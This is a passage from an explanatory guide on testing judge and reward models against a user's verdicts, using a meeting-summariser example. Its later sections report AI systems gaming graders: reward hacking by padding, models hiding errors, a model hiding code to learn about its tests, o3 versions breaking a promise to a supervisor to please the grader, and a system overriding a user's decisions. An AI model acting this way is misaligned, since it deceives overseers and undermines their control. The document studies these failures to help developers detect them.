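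- *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a set of chatbot conversations. Nine of the 12 replies that made factual claims contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. However, one user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it invented something.
- In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong, and people who understood chatbots better did better. A developer therefore can't assume that one user's chance of noticing applies to another.

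Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how different instructions affected GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when a user repeatedly pressed for a different answer. It was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on their emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their final emails were no better or worse.

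This shows that satisfaction is a poor stand-in for accuracy, even with a recent model. It isn't quite evidence of missed errors, because whether a four-day week should become standard is a matter of opinion, and people may reasonably dislike an assistant that argues with them.

### Helping the user judge

The developer can't mark a wrong date that nobody has found. One remedy is to have a second model criticise each summary before the user judges it. The evidence suggests the form of this criticism matters a great deal.

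Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems too hard for them to solve, each with an AI answer that was right half the time. The shares of answers accepted, calculated from the reported results, were:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
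| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the arguments for and against made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 53% to 47% could be chance. The safer conclusion is that a summary shouldn't come with an explanation of why it is good. Our user is also better able to judge a criticism than these participants were, because it can point to a line in the transcript that the user can check.

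The critic will also miss errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71, and several leading models together found 91. Newer models may do better. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 356 points, about 36 per paper, to find 60 of the planted errors. Some of the other points may have been real problems, but a user who gets 36 criticisms of every summary will soon stop reading them.

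A second remedy is to check the parts of an output separately. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The original automatic grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A program that checked the steps by fixed rules caught 71%, and a majority vote of judge models caught 87%. Together, the two caught 97%, because each caught some faults the other missed.

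No people took part in that test, but the approach suits meeting summaries. A program can compare every date with the transcript, and a judge model can list the decisions in the transcript and look for each one in the summary. The user then has to decide only whether a fault matters. If the developer does want the user to check a fact, it helps to show the sentence and the transcript line without the rest of the summary, because a poor overall impression can affect how the user judges the fact. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, the crowdworkers also rated it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed.

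Expert labels on a sample are slower to collect, but developers can use them to correct the rest of the data. Suppose an expert checks 100 summaries that the user approved and finds 15 with wrong dates. The developer shows these to the user with the dates marked, and the user rejects 12. About 12% of the approvals were therefore mistakes by the user's own standard, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 20%. The user's review is necessary because only the user can say which wrong dates make a summary unacceptable.

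The last remedy is to delay asking for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) points out that advice chatbots typically learn from users' immediate satisfaction, which rewards them for raising users' hopes. It instead collects feedback after showing people a simulated outcome, such as whether the product they bought does what they needed. Our developer could ask about a summary again two weeks later, when anyone who relied on the wrong launch date will probably have found out.

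Delayed verdicts have biases too. A wrong date may do no harm because a colleague corrected it, and a user may blame a good summary for a project that would have failed anyway. Tone can also affect judgement in hindsight. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) labelled chatbot answers with the system's confidence. Trust fell further when a confident answer turned out to be wrong than when a low-confidence one turned out to be right. A user who learns of an error later may therefore be reacting to the confidence as well as the mistake. It would help to ask the user about the date itself, as well as how they now feel about the summary.

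### Which verdict to model

All these remedies assume that the verdict of a better-informed user is the one to predict. Not everyone accepts this, and there are at least three candidates for the target:

| Case | What the user says now | What the user would say if informed | What the norms of the role require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date that the user missed | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Right date that the user misremembers | Reject | Accept | Accept |
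| Maria's objection left out, as the user wishes | Accept | Accept | Reject |

What the user says now has the advantage of being the only one of the three that anyone can observe. The others depend on a theory of what the user would or should think, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how little the evidence constrains such theories. Users also have reasons they don't mention. For example, someone who approves a flawed summary may know that the launch date is about to change anyway. But a system trained on these verdicts gains as much from hiding an error as from fixing it, and experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that systems do hide errors in practice.

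We have good reason to treat the informed verdict as the user's own. When our user sees the marked date and says "I wouldn't have accepted that", they are applying their own standard, not the developer's. The developer can also partly test predictions of this verdict by showing people the facts and comparing their answers.

The objection to separating users' standards from their mistakes is that it justifies overriding people. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that if a person makes any mistakes at all, their goals would be better served by someone who made the same decisions perfectly. A system that simply maximises its estimate of those goals will therefore prefer to make the decisions itself, and so "would take control away from an irrational human". The summariser, for example, could send out a summary the user had rejected, on the grounds that the user would approve of it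 if they understood it properly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet account for self-determination.

I think the charge succeeds against acting on the informed verdict, but not against predicting it. A developer can use the prediction to choose what to show the user, such as the transcript line that contradicts the date, and then let them decide. If the user still approves, that settles the matter. Whoever chooses which facts to show can still steer the answer, but facts that the user can check in the transcript leave less room for steering than arguments about what they should care about.

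Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject both these targets. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values, and that theories of rational choice don't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on.

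*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that when annotators compare two answers, they are mostly judging how well each meets the criteria for a good answer of that kind. Their comparisons may not show what they personally prefer, since a person can recognise a good set of minutes without enjoying it.

The case for role norms is strongest when other people rely on the output. If our user chaired the meeting and would rather leave out Maria's objection, more information won't change their mind. But Maria and the colleagues who read the minutes have a claim to an accurate record, and we would expect a human minute-taker to resist the request. The same norm would be overbearing in private notes that nobody else will read. It is also unclear who would negotiate these standards for the many small roles that AI systems now fill, or what a system should do when the parties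 can't agree. For circulated minutes, our developer can at least start by asking Maria and the other readers what the record has to contain.

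## Testing the model before relying on it

Whichever verdict a developer decides to predict, a model of the user's criteria is only a guess until someone checks it against verdicts that played no part in building it. The test is much the same for a reward model as for a judge model with a written rubric:

1. Before building the model, set aside whole meetings, not single summaries. Two summaries of one meeting share the same dates and decisions, so a verdict on one gives away part of the answer for the other. If the model will serve new users, set aside some users too.
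2. Finish the model, including its threshold, then draw a fresh random sample of outputs from the AI system as it runs now.
3. Have the user label each output with the transcript at hand and the model's verdict hidden.
4. Count false acceptances and false alarms separately, first overall and then for each criterion.
5. Repeat the test when the AI system, the judge or the user's work changes.

Each sample can provide a fair test only once. If a developer looks at the mistakes, rewords the rubric and tests it on the same summaries, the result will overstate how well the rubric works, because the new wording was written to fix those particular mistakes. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for people who use judge models, including whether the test set has hard cases and how the developer plans to maintain or retire the judge.

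### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose our user labels 200 summaries and counts 40 as errors. A judge model recognises 96% of the good summaries and 25% of the errors:

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to the user | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Error for the user | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The judge is right 82% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would be right 80% of the time. It passes 30 of the 40 errors. Its approval is only weak evidence that a summary is acceptable, since 84% of the summaries it passes are acceptable, compared with 80% of unchecked summaries.

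These rates are typical of those *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports for 14 language models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the models' feedback as valid or invalid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took over 200 hours. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

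A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised this to 31%, while 95.5% of the valid comments still passed. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

Jain and colleagues' other remedy corrects the estimated error rate and leaves the individual verdicts alone. If *g* is the true share of acceptable outputs, then:

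**share passed = g · (share of good outputs passed) + (1 − g) · (share of errors passed)**

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.92. A developer who knows the judge's two rates and that it passed 92% of the summaries can calculate the true figure of 80%. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates for all 14 models together. With expert labels for five models' feedback, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. Without expert labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that lets the judge's rates vary between kinds of output.

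This kind of correction can show whether a new summariser is better than the old one, but our user can't use it to identify which 30 of the 184 summaries are bad.

### How good current judges are

The judges in that study are now old, and newer ones do much better, at least when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions. They tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the 60 set-ups, and the lowest was 92.7%.

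The test was easier than judging a meeting summary because the judges saw the correct answer to each question, whereas a judge of summaries has to work out from the transcript what the summary should contain. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as a correct verdict.

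Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistake. With a short prompt, 81% of their mistakes were false acceptances, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt, though accuracy hardly changed. On 124 questions where nearly all the set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were all false alarms and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false acceptances, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers. These are shares of the judges' mistakes, so they don't measure how often a judge passes an error. But because the kind of mistake varied with the prompt and the model, a developer who changes either needs to test the judge again. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on generated text in which fewer than 8% of the studies using a judge model explicitly checked it against human judgement.

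A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people, so its verdicts need to be checked against theirs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* describes a small, older judge that gave 97% of responses exactly the same score three times in a row, but its scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.275).

Recent judges usually notice bad reasoning. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge reacted to 93% of planted fallacies. Incomplete work seems harder for them to catch. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI systems that operate computers. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, and this mistake made up two-thirds of all their errors. A summary that leaves out a decision is similarly unfinished.

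A developer therefore needs results for each criterion. The 40 errors in the example might break down like this:

| Fault | Errors | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing decision | 25 | 1 |
| Wrong date | 12 | 8 |
| Remark credited to the wrong person | 3 | 1 |

This judge is fairly useful for dates but nearly useless for decisions. The developer could keep it for dates and build a separate check for decisions. Three errors are too few to assess it on wrongly credited remarks.

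### How many errors to label

The judge caught 10 of 40 errors, but the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 14% to 40%. Labelling more good summaries wouldn't narrow this interval, because the catch rate is calculated only from errors.

The uncertainty about how many errors the judge catches matters a great deal when a developer uses that rate to correct other estimates. Suppose the judge passes 92% of a new batch of summaries. The true share of acceptable summaries is about 60% if the judge catches 14% of errors, and about 89% if it catches 40%.

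The developer needs about 72 labelled errors to estimate a rate near 25% to within 10 percentage points, and about 290 to estimate it to within 5. If a fifth of summaries are errors, the user would have to label roughly 360 random summaries for the first estimate or 1,450 for the second, which is a lot to ask of one person.

Sampling more heavily from the summaries the judge flagged will find errors faster, but the developer then has to weight the results. Suppose the judge flagged 164 of 2,000 summaries and passed 1,836. The user labels 100 from each group and finds 61 errors among the flagged summaries and 16 among the passed ones. Each labelled summary represents 1.64 summaries in the flagged group and 18.36 in the passed group, so the judge caught an estimated 100 errors and missed 294, a catch rate of about 25%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 61 of 77, or 79%. The weighted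 estimate is somewhat more precise than one from 200 random summaries, for the same amount of work.

### Whether the probabilities are right

If a model gives probabilities, the developer should also test its *calibration*. A model is calibrated if the user accepts 70% of the outputs to which it gives a 70% chance of acceptance, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure sorts outputs into groups by predicted probability and averages the gaps:

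**calibration error = Σ (share of outputs in the group) × | share accepted − average prediction |**

Suppose a model gives 50 summaries a 90% chance of being accepted and another 50 a 60% chance. The user accepts 40 of the first group and 35 of the second. The model correctly predicted the total of 75 acceptances, but its estimate was 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second, so its calibration error is 10 points. A developer who trusted the 90% estimate would expect 5 errors in the first group and get 10.

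In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four answers. They turned the four scores into probabilities that each answer was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was imperfect, so a developer can't infer one from the other. The link was strongest for questions about safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that in maths a small slip can ruin a whole answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

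A model can be well calibrated about which answer is best and still have no idea whether the user would accept it, since adding the same amount to all four scores changes none of those probabilities. To get a probability of acceptance, the developer can fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the user's verdicts:

**P(accept) = σ(a · r(x, y) + b)**

*Platt scaling* adjusts the model's scores with two parameters, where *a* stretches the scores and *b* corrects the threshold. The developer should fit both on some verdicts and measure the calibration error on others. *WildReward* (2026) used half the data for each step and reports a remaining error below 3%, although the task was to pick the better of two answers.

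*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that one pair of numbers may not suit every request. Suppose a model gives summaries of board meetings and of weekly catch-ups an 80% chance of being accepted, but the user accepts 65% of the board meeting summaries and 95% of the catch-up summaries. The model will look perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two, so the developer should check each kind of meeting separately. The guide adds that the fit goes out of date when further training changes the AI system's outputs.

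### Replacing annotators with a judge model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a judge model can replace the people who currently label outputs. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

The test leaves out each annotator in turn and asks who agrees better with the remaining annotators, the judge or the person left out. Let ρ(judge) be the share of examples on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge beats that person if the data show, beyond reasonable chance, that:

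**ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε**

ε is an allowance for the extra cost of a human annotator. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge may replace the annotators if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one combination passed.

When errors are rare, the basic test can pass a judge that catches none of them. Suppose three annotators all flag the same 8 of 100 summaries, and the judge flags none. The judge ties with each person on 92 summaries and loses on 8, so ρ(judge) is 0.92 and ρ(person) is 1. If ε is 0.15, the judge beats all three people and passes the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a developer who wants to detect errors should use it or include many more faulty summaries.

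The test also has a version for comparing a judge with a single expert, which is closer to our user's case. The basic version treats the group's opinion as the standard, so a judge could match three colleagues very well and still miss a rule that only our user applies. For one user, it is more useful to compare how often the judge agrees with the user against how often the user gives the same verdict when judging an item again.

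### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are an easy way to compare reward models before the user labels anything. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 cases in six categories, including factuality, maths and safety. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most cases have one good answer and three bad ones, so a model guessing at random would get 25% of them right.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new questions from people, while most other benchmarks reuse questions from existing tests. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and their scores correlated highly with how well the reward models worked in practice. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with *worse* results after training.

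A high score on RewardBench 2 is a reason to shortlist a reward model. It is weak evidence that the model will predict our user's verdicts, because our user had no part in deciding which answers were good. The benchmark has no meeting transcripts with a missing decision, and picking the best of four answers doesn't require knowing this user's threshold for an error. A reward model with a lower score could easily predict our user's verdicts better after being fitted to a few hundred of them.

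### When the model becomes a training target

A model that passes all these tests can still fail once a developer trains an AI system to score highly on it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned score, using a large reward model in place of people so that they could track the "true" score throughout. The two scores rose together at first, but eventually the true score fell while the learned score kept rising.

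Suppose our user gives a summary one point for each decision it records and takes off a quarter of a point for every 100 words. Complete summaries in the training data were longer, so the reward model has learned to add a quarter of a point for every 100 words instead. The meeting made five decisions:

| Length in words | Decisions recorded | Learned score | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
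| 400 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

If the test sample contains only summaries of 200 to 600 words, the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Training a system against this reward model improves its summaries at first, because longer summaries record more decisions. Once a summary includes all five decisions, only padding can raise its score. The test doesn't reveal that the model rewards padding, because the original system never wrote 1,200-word summaries.

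Liu and colleagues explain that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model limits this kind of exploitation by keeping the system's outputs closer to those the user has judged. But the penalty can't correct the reward or show when the user's score has peaked. To detect the peak, the developer has to pause training at intervals and have the user judge a small fresh sample of outputs. Training has gone too far if the learned score is still rising while the user's verdicts are getting worse.

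The padded answers that Rezaei and colleagues describe show that rubrics have the same weakness. Even a complete rubric depends on the judge that applies it. If the judge catches most wrong dates in summaries but almost no missing decisions, training will reduce wrong dates and do little about omissions. Training may even increase omissions if leaving out a decision makes a summary read better.

Newer systems also exploit the way people score them. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

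### Serving the user or the grader

An AI system that has learned what its grader rewards may aim for that instead of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a system that aims for reward and one that aims for what the user wants behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

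Their method makes the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, according to which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is:

**grader gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of the same style when users want it and the grader doesn't**

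A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might treat a strange claim in its instructions as false or as part of a test. They gave the grader and another party opposing preferences because a model told only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less.

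The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave the work unfinished. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished work | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
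|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only under that condition would have thought training had improved the model.

The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tasks. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tasks a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages don't carry over to current products. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

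A developer who trains a summariser against a model of our user's criteria has built such a grader. High scores from it are poor evidence that the summariser serves the user. The developer should keep some of the user's verdicts out of training and check closely for faults the grader is known to miss. If summaries omit decisions more often as training proceeds but get fewer dates wrong, training is fitting the summariser to the grader rather than to the user's criteria.

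### After a poor result

The way a model fails a test usually suggests how to fix it. If the model ranks summaries well but puts the threshold in the wrong place, the developer needs more accept-or-reject verdicts rather than more comparisons. If it misses one kind of fault, the user can mark examples of that fault or explain it in a comment. If the user's verdicts on the same summaries keep changing, more data won't help much, and the developer should reconsider how the question is worded.

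Another option is to narrow the task. The judge in the example could check dates and leave decisions to the user, or handle weekly catch-ups but not board meetings. The developer has to test the narrower version separately, because results for all summaries together may not hold for one kind.

The developer can also send doubtful cases to the user. Suppose the user reads the 16 summaries that the judge flagged and the 60 it was least sure about among the 184 it passed. If those 60 contain 20 of the 30 errors the judge missed, the user catches 30 of the 40 errors by reading 76 summaries instead of 200. Ten errors remain among the 124 unread summaries, a rate of about 8%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mentions a method, Trust or Escalate, that uses labelled examples to set the cut-off to guarantee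 a chosen level of agreement with people.

This fails if the judge assigns high confidence to its wrong judgments, and adding a second judge model may not help. The same paper cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting among a jury of judge models helped little because the models shared errors. Doubtful cases should therefore go to a person.

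Sometimes it is better not to automate the judgement. *LLJ Cards* includes the question "Should the concept be evaluated at all?", and for some of our user's criteria the answer may be no. If the judge misses most omissions and its uncertainty estimates don't show where they are, the user still has to compare every summary with the transcript. An automatic "passed" label would then save no work, and it might lead the user to skip the comparison.
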